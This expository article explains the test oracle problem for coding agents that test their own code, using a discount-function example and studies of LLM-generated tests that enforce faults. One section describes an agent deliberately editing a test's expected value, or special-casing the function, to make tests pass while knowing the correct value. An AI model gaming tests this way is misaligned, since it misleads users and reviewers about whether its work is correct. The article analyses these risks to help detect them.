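# The test oracle problem when coding agents test their own code

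## What a test oracle is and why self-testing strains it

A test oracle is whatever is used to decide whether a program's output for a given input is correct. It can be a formal specification, a table of known answers, an older version of the program, or a person who knows what the program is for. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. A computer can generate thousands of inputs and run a program on them without help, but checking whether the outputs are correct requires something outside the run.

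Programmers faced this problem long before language models, but it is more acute with coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files, run commands and act on the results. When asked for a new function, an agent will often write the function, write tests for it, run them and report that they pass. The value of that report depends on the expected results in the tests, which the agent also chose.

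### Inputs, assertions and expected values

A unit test checks one small piece of a program. It runs the code on a given input and ends in an assertion, a line that fails the test when a stated condition is false. *Oracle Testing* (2020), an essay in the programming newsletter Computer Things, uses the example `assert mult(2,3) == 6` and separates the call to `mult` from the comparison of its output with an expected value. Anyone can make the call without knowing how to multiply, but the test also needs a source for the expected value, 6, and that source is the oracle. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) likewise treats the oracle as a part of testing separate from the program and the tests.

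A test can have a good input but a bad expected value. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports how often tests that a language model wrote for four collections of programming tasks triggered and detected faults. A test triggers a fault when its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and detects the fault when it also fails because of that difference. The triggering rates ranged from 0.32 to 0.62, and the detection rates from 0.03 to 0.08. The model often found an input that triggered the fault but did not write an assertion that caught it.

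### Howden's term and Weyuker's programs

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In 1981 Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking test output, which could be a table, a hand-calculated value, a simulated result or an informal description of the requirements. (The software tester Michael Bolton quotes and disputes the passage on his blog, DevelopSense.) The word "external" is important for self-testing because a hand-calculated value can differ from a program's output only if it did not simply come from the program.

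Elaine Weyuker's paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) concerns programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance, because people write them to find it out. A simulation of an unbuilt bridge is an example. Testers can still use partial knowledge to reject some wrong outputs. An output of 4.2 for the cosine of 72 must be wrong, because cosines lie between -1 and 1. Davis and Weyuker also proposed the pseudo-oracle, a second program for the same task, perhaps written by a different team or in a different language. If the two outputs disagree, at least one program is wrong. Agreement is evidence that the outputs are right only if the teams worked independently, since two teams that misread the task in the same way would produce the same wrong output.

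### A discount rule and its missing cap

For most programs, unlike Weyuker's, somebody knows at least roughly what the program should do and has told the programmer. Suppose a shop asks for a function that computes the discount on an order under the rule "orders of 100 dollars or more get 10 percent off, with the discount capped at 30 dollars".

```python
# Faulty version: the cap is missing
def discount(total):
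    if total >= 100:
        return total / 10
    return 0

# Reference version
def discount(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return min(total / 10, 30)
    return 0
```

A reference version is one that people treat as correct when judging tests. Here the reference and faulty versions agree on every order up to 300 dollars, because 10 percent of such an order is at most 30. They differ on orders above 300 dollars. For an order of 400 dollars, the faulty version returns 40 and the reference version returns 30.

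Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, with 317 publications, covers specified oracles, which check a program against a formal specification. For the discount function, a specification would state that the result is 0 for totals below 100 dollars and the smaller of total/10 and 30 for totals of 100 dollars or more. A machine could then check any output. But few projects have such a specification, and specifications go out of date quickly.

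Another 245 publications deal with derived oracles, which draw on documentation, an earlier version of the program, records of past runs, or a pseudo-oracle. Some derived oracles check a relation between several runs and need no exact answer for any of them. One such relation is that a larger order never gets a smaller discount, but the faulty version satisfies it. Checking that orders of 400 and 500 dollars get the same discount would expose the fault, but only a person who already had the cap in mind would think of it.

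Implicit oracles (76 publications) need no knowledge of the particular program, since a crash or a memory leak is almost always a bug. They cannot detect the missing cap, because the faulty function returns 40 without any error. The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to check the outputs. The aim there is to reduce that work by using fewer and shorter tests and inputs that a person can understand.

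A request to a coding agent is a form of textual documentation, which testers can use to derive oracles. Barr and colleagues describe such texts as partial and ambiguous, but still valuable because developers are more likely to write them than formal specifications. The discount rule is clearer than most requests. It settles the discount on an order of 400 dollars, but not whether an order of 105.55 dollars gets 10.55 or 10.56 dollars off.

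### Four classes of test

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests by running each on a faulty version and a reference version of the code. A test can pass or fail on each version, which gives four classes, and a test of the discount function can illustrate each class.

| Assertion | Faulty version | Reference version | Class |
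|---|---|---|---|
| `discount(400) == 30` | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| `discount(400) == 40` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| `discount(200) == 20` | passes | passes | weak |
| `discount(50) == 5` | fails | fails | invalid |

The invalid test is based on a misunderstanding of the rule, since an order of 50 dollars gets no discount. Tests can also be invalid for other reasons, such as a false assumption about the environment.

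The survey by Barr and colleagues defines terms that help describe what is wrong with each test. It defines an oracle D as a partial function from a test activity (roughly, an input and the observed response) to true or false. The function is partial because D may have no verdict on some inputs. The survey compares D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)).

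Each assertion in the table is then an oracle for a single input. The fault-revealing test is sound and complete for orders of 400 dollars. The weak test is sound and complete for orders of 200 dollars, but it does not check the orders where the fault lies. The fault-enforcing test is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts the wrong answer 40 and rejects the right answer 30. The invalid test has the same defect, since it accepts 5 and rejects 0. The only difference is that the faulty program does not make the invalid test's mistake. Running a test therefore exposes a wrong expected value unless the program is wrong in the same way.

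This is why you learn so little from a passing run on faulty code. Of the four classes, only the fault-enforcing and the weak tests pass there, and telling them apart requires also running them on the reference version, which nobody has during ordinary development. The programmer sees two passing tests, one of which is harmless, while the other asserts that customers should get 10 dollars more than the shop intended.

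Existing test generators accept only passing tests, which makes the problem worse. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that when the code is faulty, this rule can accept only weak and fault-enforcing tests, and it discards every test that would have revealed the fault. To measure what the rule discards, they also kept tests that still failed after up to six rounds of revision. Even with those tests included, they found several times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones. The rule does little harm when the code is correct, because a test that passes on correct code cannot require a wrong answer, but whoever applies the rule does not know whether the code is correct.

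Line coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, doesn't reveal the fault either. The tests `discount(50) == 0` and `discount(200) == 20` together execute every line of the faulty function but miss the fault. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of tests in agents' real-world patches, cites earlier work in which even mature test suites executed far more code than they checked.

A fault-enforcing test misleads people both before and after the fault is fixed. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, in which a tester believes that a faulty program has passed, from a false alarm, in which a tester believes that a correct one has failed. The assertion `discount(400) == 40` produces a miss as long as the cap is absent. When somebody adds the cap, the assertion produces a false alarm, and that person has to work out whether the repair broke something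 or the test was always wrong.

All four labels depend on the reference version. Disagreeing with Howden, Bolton argues on DevelopSense that an output is correct only relative to some model or principle, and that any oracle may itself be wrong. If the shop had meant a cap of 50 dollars and mistyped it, 40 dollars would be the right discount on a 400-dollar order, and the "fault-enforcing" test would be the good one. Comparing the code with the request cannot reveal that kind of mistake. The labels measure agreement with what the shop asked for, which is the most a coding agent can be expected to know unless it asks.

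### The agent's loop

Barr and colleagues credit Alan Turing with being the first to see the need to separate the tester from the developer. In his scheme, the two communicate through assertions, which the developer writes and the tester checks. A coding agent that tests its own work does both jobs within one conversation.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's loop as three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the loop runs in OpenAI's agent. The surrounding program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a command to run the tests, or a message to the user. The program executes a tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model responds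 with a message.

When the agent writes its next expected value, its prompt contains the request, its own code and the output of earlier runs, so it could take the value from any of them. The basic loop also has no independent check of the result. The model decides when to stop, and passing tests are a natural point to do so. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes the agent handing back "something it believes works", which the user then checks by hand.

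In a typical session for the discount request, the agent would read the rule, write `discount`, write some tests, run them, revise whatever fails and stop when everything passes. The expected value for a 400-dollar order should be calculated from the rule: 10 percent of 400 is 40, and the cap reduces it to 30. At several points in the session, the agent can end up with an expected value that doesn't come from the rule.

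The agent may overlook the cap when it first reads the rule. It then writes both the function and the test from that misreading, so the function returns 40, the test expects 40, and the test passes. A pseudo-oracle from a separate team is much more likely to catch this error than a test by the same author in the same session.

The agent may also read the rule correctly but make a mistake in the code, then write the tests while looking at that code. It can then get the expected value for 400 dollars by tracing the code line by line, or by running the function and copying the output into the assertion. Either way, the test compares the program with itself, so it lacks Howden's external mechanism.

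Tests can be weak even when their expected values come from the request. An agent that tests orders of 50, 100 and 200 dollars can correctly derive every expected value from the rule, but its tests don't check any order above 300 dollars.

Revision is the most delicate step. Suppose the agent has written the good test, `discount(400) == 30`, and the function returns 40. Either the code or the test could be at fault. Charoosaei and colleagues note that a developer investigates which one is wrong, while automatic test generators treat the code as correct and repair or discard the test. A coding agent can add the missing `min` to the code or change 30 to 40 in the test, and the next run passes either way. The error message contains the 40, but the agent has to go back to the request for the 30.

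In long sessions, an agent may lose parts of the request itself. Both agents condense the conversation when it approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once. Anthropic says that its summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A one-line request would probably survive. A cap that the user mentioned in passing or in the middle of a long list of conditions is more likely to be lost, while the code without the cap remains on disk for the agent to read again.

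### Honest errors and deliberate shortcuts

An agent may write `assert discount(400) == 40` by mistake, because it overlooked the cap or relied on its own code and took 40 to be the right answer. It may also do so deliberately, if it had worked out that the request calls for 30 but changed the test because that was an easier way to make it pass. "Deliberately" can simply mean that the agent's recorded reasoning or messages contain the right value and its edits contradict it. A reviewer can check for this without deciding whether language models have intentions.

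An agent can also take a shortcut in the program itself. It could leave the good test alone and special-case the function by adding a line that returns 30 when the total is exactly 400. An order of 500 dollars would still get 50 dollars off.

The test file alone does not show whether the agent misread the rule or had the right value and departed from it. The four classes do not separate these cases either, since they record only how a test behaves on two versions of a program. Telling them apart requires reading the session record, and even that may not show where a number came from. The two cases need different remedies. A clearer request, or a second reader who has not seen the code, can correct a misreading of the rule. If the agent already has the right value and departs from it, a clearer request does not help, but limiting which tests it can see and which files it can change does.

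## Assertions that record what the code already does

An agent that runs `discount(400)`, sees 40 and writes `assert discount(400) == 40` has written a regression assertion, one whose expected value comes from the program's current behaviour. Programmers used such assertions long before coding agents existed. A regression is a fault that a change introduces into working code, and the simplest way to notice one is to compare the program's output before and after the change. *Automatic Generation of Unit Regression Tests* states that regression testing "uses a previous version of the code as an oracle". Such a test can show that behaviour has changed, but not that it was wrong to begin with.

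### Recording behaviour on purpose

A characterization test records what existing code does when nobody knows exactly what it should do. In *Characterization Testing*, Michael Feathers demonstrates the method on a Java function that seems to strip HTML-like tags from text. He names his test `x` and, as a placeholder, asserts that the function returns null for the input "plain text". The test fails, and the error message contains the actual output. He pastes that output into the assertion and renames the test after what he has learned. He admits that this feels like cheating, but the test will show whether a later rewrite changes the function's behaviour.

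If a programmer inherits the faulty `discount` but not the rule, and wants to tidy up the code, the recorded 40 is the right expected value. The shop wanted 30, but the test only has to check whether the tidying changed any results. Adding the cap would be a separate change. Feathers also gives a reason to keep behaviour that looks wrong. Early in his career he fixed a bug on request, and users complained because they had come to depend on it. He concludes that a system in production becomes, in a way, its own specification.

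*Empirical characterization testing* (2025), an essay on a programming blog, raises a concern about changing a test to make it pass, since the new assertion might be one that can never fail. The essay suggests temporarily breaking the code to confirm that the test fails. This checks that the assertion can detect a change, but not that the expected value is correct. If a programmer changes `discount` so that it returns 41, the assertion `discount(400) == 40` fails whether or not 40 is the right discount.

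Several widely used tools automate the recording. In Jest, a JavaScript testing tool, a snapshot test saves the program's output to a file on its first run and compares later outputs with that file. Jest's *Snapshot Testing* attributes a mismatch to either a bug in the code or an out-of-date snapshot. A single command re-records all failing snapshots, including those that fail because of a bug, so the programmer has to fix any bugs first. Because a new snapshot always passes, Jest does not write snapshots on the servers that automatically check a project's changes unless explicitly told to.

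EvoSuite and Randoop (2024), both for Java, also generate the inputs. EvoSuite's developers describe its assertions as a summary of current behaviour, which a programmer can read as suggested oracles and keep as protection against later faults. Randoop writes two separate test files. One contains tests that expose violations of general contracts, such as an object that is not equal to itself, and the other contains regression assertions. The manual recommends fixing the errors exposed by the first file, rerunning the tool until it finds no more, and only then adding the regression tests to the project. But a missing cap violates no general contract, so Randoop would record the 40 from a Java version of `discount` in the regression file.

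### When the recorded behaviour is wrong

All of these practices assume that the present behaviour is correct, or at least that somebody wants to keep it for now. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, make the assumption explicit. They call a test t a hardening test for a revision R of a program if it passes on R and would rightly fail on some possible next revision R′:

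Passes_R(t) ∧ ∃R′ (Parent(R′) = R ∧ Fails_R′(t) ∧ Oracle_R′(t) = fail)

Here the oracle gives the verdict a test should return on a given revision. A strong hardening test must also pass correctly on R, which adds the condition Oracle_R(t) = pass.

On the faulty `discount`, the assertion `discount(400) == 40` meets the first definition but not the second. It can catch some future faults, such as a change that leaves large orders with no discount, but it also fails when someone fixes the present fault by adding the cap.

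A generator that produces only tests that pass on the current revision cannot catch bugs already in that revision, whether they are new or years old. Harman and colleagues call this the "Regression Only Trap". The Meta generators they describe therefore propose each test to an engineer, who confirms that the test should pass before it enters the code base.

People can overlook a recorded error too. In *Best practices for using update_\*_test_checks.py*, a discussion among developers of the LLVM compiler project, one contributor describes introducing a bug and missing it because a script had written the expected output. The contributor thought they might have noticed the mistake if the expected output had been written by hand.

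The assumption that users depend on existing behavior is weakest for new code. Nobody depends yet on a function that a coding agent has just written, so its output is not evidence of what anyone wants. Users of the legacy code that Feathers describes, by contrast, had years to come to depend on a bug.

### How filtering removes the tests that could reveal a fault

A test generator can produce regression assertions without copying the code's outputs, by letting a language model propose expected values and then keeping only the tests that pass. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) examined two tools that worked this way.

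The first, Codium's CoverAgent, measured how much of the code the existing tests executed and asked a model for several new tests. It dropped those that did not compile or run, then those that failed on the current code, and finally those that did not increase coverage. It repeated the cycle, telling the model to avoid tests like the ones that had failed. The second tool, CoverUp, asked for tests of lines that no test had executed. When a test failed, CoverUp sent the model the failure details and asked for a repair, and it moved on after a set number of attempts.

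Suppose the model proposes three tests for the faulty discount function: `discount(50) == 0`, `discount(400) == 30` and `discount(400) == 40`. The first and third pass. CoverAgent discards the second and steers the model away from similar tests, which probably means fewer tests of large orders, where the fault is. CoverUp shows the model that the function returned 40 where the test expected 30, and the easiest repair is to change the expected value to 40. The two passing tests already execute every line of the function, so both tools stop adding tests.

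Mathews and Nagappan ran the tools on 287 faulty programs that students had submitted in an introductory Python course, and checked every test against a reference solution. CoverAgent rejected 470 tests or suites that would have revealed a fault, and CoverUp rejected 400. Of the 287 suites that CoverAgent delivered, 171 (59.6 percent) passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one, as did 62 of CoverUp's 91 (68.1 percent). CoverUp delivered nothing for the other 196 programs, so it produced bad suites for about 22 percent of the programs it tried.

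GitHub Copilot, which at the time generated tests without running them, did much better on the same programs. It revealed the fault in 194 cases and enforced it in only 12. The contrast suggests that filtering caused much of the other two products' worse results, though the three products differ in other ways too, and small homework functions are easier to understand than most production code. Copilot also made the same kind of mistake. Given a function `find_sum(a, b)` that wrongly added 1 to every sum, it wrote five assertions with the wrong sums, including one that 0 plus 0 is 1.

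SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1 from January 2016 to May 2019. Both filtering tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

Tool builders have a reason to filter out failing tests, because many of them are bad. Of the tests CoverAgent rejected, 1,296 also failed on the reference solution, almost three times as many as would have revealed a fault. A programmer who had to read all the failing tests might soon start ignoring them.

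### Injecting faults into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

Charoosaei and colleagues ran a much larger test of what such a filter lets through. They took 145 pull requests, or proposed changes, that developers had reviewed and merged into three mature Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. The researchers then made small automatic edits to the functions involved, such as replacing an arithmetic operator, altering a constant or changing a return value. This produced 60,780 altered versions, or mutants.

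The researchers discarded every mutant that made an existing test fail, since a team would presumably notice a fault that its own tests detect. Some of the remaining mutants might not have changed the code's behaviour, so the researchers gave a model up to eight attempts per mutant to write a test that passed on the original code and failed on the mutant. They kept the 17,538 mutants for which the model succeeded.

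Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then acted as a developer's assistant. It received the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the diff between them, but never the correct version. Its task was to write a passing test that covered the changed lines. If the test failed, the model received the result and could revise the test, for up to six turns. Charoosaei and colleagues ran each of the resulting 16,416 tests on the faulty and reference versions and sorted them into the four classes.

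| Class | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 90 (2.6%) | 81 (2.4%) | 455 (4.8%) |
| Fault-enforcing | 587 (16.9%) | 281 (8.4%) | 1,614 (16.9%) |
| Weak | 2,251 (64.6%) | 2,333 (69.5%) | 3,961 (41.4%) |
| Invalid | 555 (15.9%) | 660 (19.7%) | 3,548 (37.0%) |

Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of the tests enforced the fault and 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed it, making fault-enforcing tests 3.5 to 6.5 times as common. The shares are uncertain because pull requests varied widely. SciPy's fault-enforcing share, for example, could plausibly be between 8 and 26 percent. But fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones in every project, and in 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one injected fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

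Between 37 and 57 percent of these tests expected the code to raise an exception, an error that interrupts the program, rather than return a wrong value. In one SciPy case, the injected fault inverted a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call with default settings crashed, and the model wrote a test asserting that the call should crash. Randoop also treats any exception as correct by default, because it has no information about which inputs a function is meant to accept. Even with exceptions excluded, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by between 2.6 and 4.3 to one.

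Accepting only passing tests causes part of this imbalance. Among the tests that an ordinary generator would have kept, the fault-enforcing share rises to 21 percent in SciPy, 11 percent in Qiskit and 29 percent in pandas. The researchers also counted failing tests, but this only partly corrects for the rule, because the model had already spent up to six turns trying to make its test pass and could have replaced a correct expected value in the process. Charoosaei and colleagues leave it to future work to drop the passing requirement, which would separate its effect from the model's own tendency to take expected values from the code. Experiments that hide the code from the test writer address that tendency more directly.

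Using injected faults in place of real ones affects the results. Simple edits to operators and constants underrepresent mistakes in algorithm design and forgotten requirements like the discount cap. When the researchers inspected the fault-revealing tests by hand, they found that many concerned obvious and unrealistic faults. They had also kept only faults that a model could detect, so the share of fault-revealing tests is probably higher than it would be for real code. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might recognise more faults, but the researchers suspect that it might also follow the instruction to produce a passing test more faithfully.

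The model also worked from code and test results, whereas the discount session included a request describing what the change should do. The figures therefore apply best to an agent adding tests to code someone else has finished.

### What happens to these tests over time

Later work on the projects rarely exposed the bad tests in a study by Charoosaei and colleagues. They put each fault back into the code as it stood after every later pull request, up to 49 of them, and reran its fault-enforcing test on the faulty and correct versions. By the end, 83 to 91 percent of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others stopped doing so because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The generated tests revealed only 7 of 2,480 faults, all in pandas, and only because later code happened to crash on them.

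This is less surprising than it sounds, because a passing test keeps passing until someone changes the behaviour it checks, and the simulation assumed that nobody had found the fault. The percentages measure how long the test keeps passing with the fault in place if nobody intervenes, not how long a real team would take to intervene. The developers' own tests give some idea of that. At some later point, one of them failed on the fault in 36 percent of the SciPy cases, but in only 6 percent for Qiskit and 8 percent for pandas.

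In a second simulation, the researchers started from one pull request and moved through the later ones, adding another fault and its test wherever a suitable one existed, until some versions of the code contained as many as 24 faults. They describe this as a deliberately adverse stress test, not a model of how real projects develop. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83 to 92 percent of the faults. The other faults in the code changed a test's verdict in only 55 of 44,974 runs.

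The developers' tests caught 14 percent of the accumulated faults in Qiskit, 21 percent in pandas and 30 percent in SciPy. These are lower bounds, because some tests failed only when all the faults were present and the researchers could not attribute those failures to any one fault. Counting them would raise the figures to 34, 41 and 57 percent. Low rates were to be expected, since the study included only faults that the existing tests had missed.

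### When a correct fix breaks the test

A fault-enforcing test raises a false alarm when a programmer fixes the code. The fix may come months after the agent's session, once the shop's bookkeeper has noticed that large orders are discounted too much. When the programmer adds the missing `min`, the test suite reports that it expected 40 and got 30, which is the same kind of message a real regression would produce.

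The programmer has to find out which number is right. This can mean reading the history of both the function and the test, finding the original request, or asking the shop. Randoop's manual suggests temporarily restoring the old behaviour of the suspected code to see whether the failures disappear. That would confirm which change caused them, which the programmer already knows here, but it wouldn't show whether the change or the test is wrong.

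If nobody can find the original rule, developers may keep the test and undo the fix. The test has passed for months, so it looks like a deliberate decision. Undoing the fix can even seem like the careful choice, because users often depend on odd behaviour, as Feathers's did. Charoosaei and colleagues see this as a form of technical debt, work that a project puts off now and has to do later with more effort. A coding agent that makes the fix faces the same choice. It can also get rid of the failure by editing the assertion, which would be right in this case but disastrous if the agent made a habit of it and edited good tests too.

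### Reporting failing tests instead of discarding them

A generator could also treat a failing test as a possible bug report. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. When an engineer submits a change, the system looks for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new code. In one version of the system, a model infers from the change and its description what the engineer was trying to do and what could go wrong. The system then builds versions of the code with those mistakes and writes tests that detect them. This approach found at least one test that failed only on the new code for 7.9 percent of changes, compared with 4.0 percent for a version that treated every change as faulty.

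Most of these failures were harmless, because code changes are meant to alter behaviour. Automatic assessors, some based on rules and some on language models, cut human review by about 70 percent. The team contacted engineers about 41 failures and asked whether the new behaviour was intended. Eight were bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, so finding eight bugs seems worth the 33 false alarms.

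Without such assessors, there would be more false alarms. In the data from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, every version contained a fault, but only 11 to 14 percent of the tests that still failed after six turns revealed it, and the rest were invalid. Most real changes contain no fault, so the share of failing tests that are invalid would probably be even higher in practice.

Meta's system still uses the previous version of the code as its oracle. If `discount` had once included the cap and a rewrite dropped it, a test for a $400 order would pass on the old version and fail on the new one. But when an agent writes the function for the first time and omits the cap, there is no earlier version to compare it with.

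### Marking recorded values as unverified

A project that wants to keep recorded values can at least mark them as such. Randoop puts a comment above each one: "Regression assertion (captures the current behavior of the code)". LLVM adopted a similar practice in 2015, when Knight (2015), in *Make utils/update_llc_test_checks.py note that the assertions are autogenerated*, changed one of the project's scripts so that it added a note to the test files it filled in. For the discount function, such a test might look like this:

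```python
def test_discount_400_recorded():
    # Recorded from the code's output; not checked against the request
    assert discount(400) == 40
```

The programmer who later adds the cap would then know that the 40 only records what the code returned, and could change it after checking the rule. Keeping recorded tests in separate files, as Randoop does, would also let an agent report them separately, with a message such as "twelve tests pass, of which five only record current output", which is more useful than "twelve tests pass".

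The developers of the Chromium browser record output even when they know it is wrong. Chromium's *Web Test Expectations and Baselines* explains that a new baseline "may be codifying errors", and that the team accepts this because the test can still check everything else on the page. A separate bug report tracks the fault. This works because somebody has already recognised the output as wrong. Nobody has recognised the missing cap as an error, which is why it would need a label.

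A person still has to compare the labeled value with the request, because labeling 40 does not make it correct. After that, the comment should be removed, or readers will learn to ignore such comments.

Assertions written by coding agents are harder to label. Randoop can label its assertions reliably because it takes their values from a run of the code. A language model can arrive at the 40 in several ways, and it may not be able to report correctly which one it used. The program that runs the agent could automatically label a value that the agent copies from the output of an earlier command. If the model worked out the value by reading the code, there would be no such output to match, and the test would carry no warning.

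## How seeing the code changes the expected values

An agent can arrive at the 40 for `discount(400)` without running anything, simply by reading the function. The worry about this can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. A test reveals a fault only if its expected value differs from the faulty program's output.
2. An expected value derived from the faulty code does not differ from that output.
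3. An agent with the code in view tends to derive its expected values from the code.

If all three hold, an agent that can see faulty code will tend to write tests that miss the fault.

The first premise follows from what an assertion does. The faulty function returns 40 for a 400-dollar order, so a test of that order fails only if it expects a different value. The second premise is almost as safe. A model might make a mistake while tracing the code and expect 45, but that test would be invalid because it would fail on the reference version as well as the faulty one. A tracing mistake would reveal the fault only if it happened to produce the correct value.

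The third premise is about how language models behave, so only experiments can settle it. An agent working on the discount function could take the 30 from the rule and ignore the code, as a careful human tester would, or it could rely on its memory of similar programs. The experiments have to vary what a model sees while keeping the task and the fault the same.

### Early experiments

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, gave four language models a Java method, a test without its final check and a candidate assertion, and asked them to say in one word whether the assertion was correct. The researchers paired correct assertions from 24 open-source projects first with the original method and then with a version containing an injected fault. A model judging by the intended behaviour would accept the assertion both times.

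All four models accepted correct assertions less often when the code was faulty, by 6 to 16 percentage points. A drop is unsurprising with the simplest prompt, which gave a model little besides the code to go on, but it remained when the prompt also included the method's documentation. GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons before answering, accepted 92 percent of the correct assertions when the code was correct and 65 percent when it was faulty. When the researchers asked for an explanation of one rejection, the answer was that the method "is expected to return -2", a number that came from the code. This explanation fits the pattern, though such explanations may not show how a model reached its verdict.

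Names also affected accuracy, which fell by up to 15 points when the researchers replaced descriptive test and variable names with generic ones. A test name such as `test_discount_is_capped` contains a little information from the request that a model can use.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had models write the tests. They gave 11 models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation five kinds of prompt for 470 short programming tasks. They then measured how many of the tests passed on a correct program, and how many faulty programs from a separate collection the correct tests detected. These are the averages over three benchmarks:

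| What the model saw | Correct tests | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Task and correct code | 73.9% | 47.4% |
| Task and faulty code | 47.1% | 38.1% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 35.5% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 23.3% |

Adding faulty code to the task description reduced the share of correct tests from 72 to 47 percent, no better than when the models saw the faulty code without the description. Detection of faulty programs fell by only 2.5 points, and the task description still improved it a great deal. One correct test is enough to detect a faulty program, so a suite can contain many wrong tests and still succeed, especially if the program fails on many inputs.

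Huang and colleagues also found that models were misled less by their own code than by code from elsewhere. Replacing correct code with faulty code lowered test accuracy by 17.1 points when others had written the code and by 8.5 points when the model had written it. This is mildly reassuring about agents that test their own work, although the results varied widely between models.

### Tests written before and after the code

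*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a coding agent's situation. The experiment used five models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 (70B). The tasks came from three public benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP consist of short Python exercises, and BigCodeBench has harder tasks that draw on 139 Python libraries.

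The faulty programs were ones the models had written themselves. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them against the benchmark's own tests. They dropped programs that crashed, and also those that failed more than half the tests, because such faults are too easy to find. From the rest they kept one program per task, the one with the highest score on

D(i) = 1 − |F_i| / |T|

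where T is the set of benchmark tests and F_i is the set of tests that program i fails. A program that fails 2 of 40 tests scores 0.95. The faulty `discount` would qualify as long as no more than half the tests used orders above 300 dollars.

The models then wrote tests under four conditions. In three of them, the model started a new session and saw the task alone, the faulty program alone, or both. In the fourth, it continued the same session, which already contained the task and the faulty program as the model's earlier answer. The models could repair tests that did not compile, but nobody asked them to make failing tests pass, so the results do not come from filtering out failing tests.

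Tests written from the task alone detected about 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent for tests written later in the same session. Adding the faulty program to the task in a new session had a similar effect, with an average loss of 13.2 percentage points. The paper prints its losses with a percent sign, but they must be percentage points, since a relative loss of 13 percent would only reduce 25 percent to about 22.

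The table shows how many percentage points each model lost compared with the tests it wrote from the task alone. The last three columns cover prompting techniques meant to improve tests.

| Model | Code added to task | Same session | Summary first | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
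| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Average | 13.2 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 |

The paper's summary gives 11.7 for the same session and 13.4 for step-by-step reasoning, about a point lower than its per-model figures imply. Every loss in the table is statistically significant.

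The most direct evidence for the third premise is the comparison between code alone and code with the task. Models that also saw the task did only 1.9 points better on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. For the discount function, this would mean that including "capped at 30 dollars" in the prompt hardly improved the tests. Huang and colleagues found that the task description made a bigger difference to detection, perhaps because they picked their faulty programs at random, while the later study picked faults that few tests expose.

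### Triggering a fault without detecting it

Konstantinou and colleagues measured fault triggering and detection separately to check whether models that see the code were just choosing worse inputs. Triggering a fault depends only on the input, while detecting it also requires the right expected value. Any test of `discount(400)` triggers the fault, but only one that expects 30 detects it. So when a suite triggers a fault without detecting it, the problem is in its assertions.

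Tests written from the task alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates, which suggests that seeing the code did not lead to worse inputs. Code shows where a program branches and which values lie near a boundary, so someone who reads `if total >= 100` knows to test 99 and 100. But reading the code also suggests what the answers should be, and those answers are wrong when the code is wrong. The researchers did not check the expected values directly, but the gap between triggering and detection suggests that wrong expected values explain the lower detection rates.

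The number of tests does not explain the results either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the tasks alone and 7,789 when asked to verify its own work, yet the smaller set detected more faults. GPT-5-mini also did best when it worked from the tasks alone, the condition in which it wrote the fewest tests.

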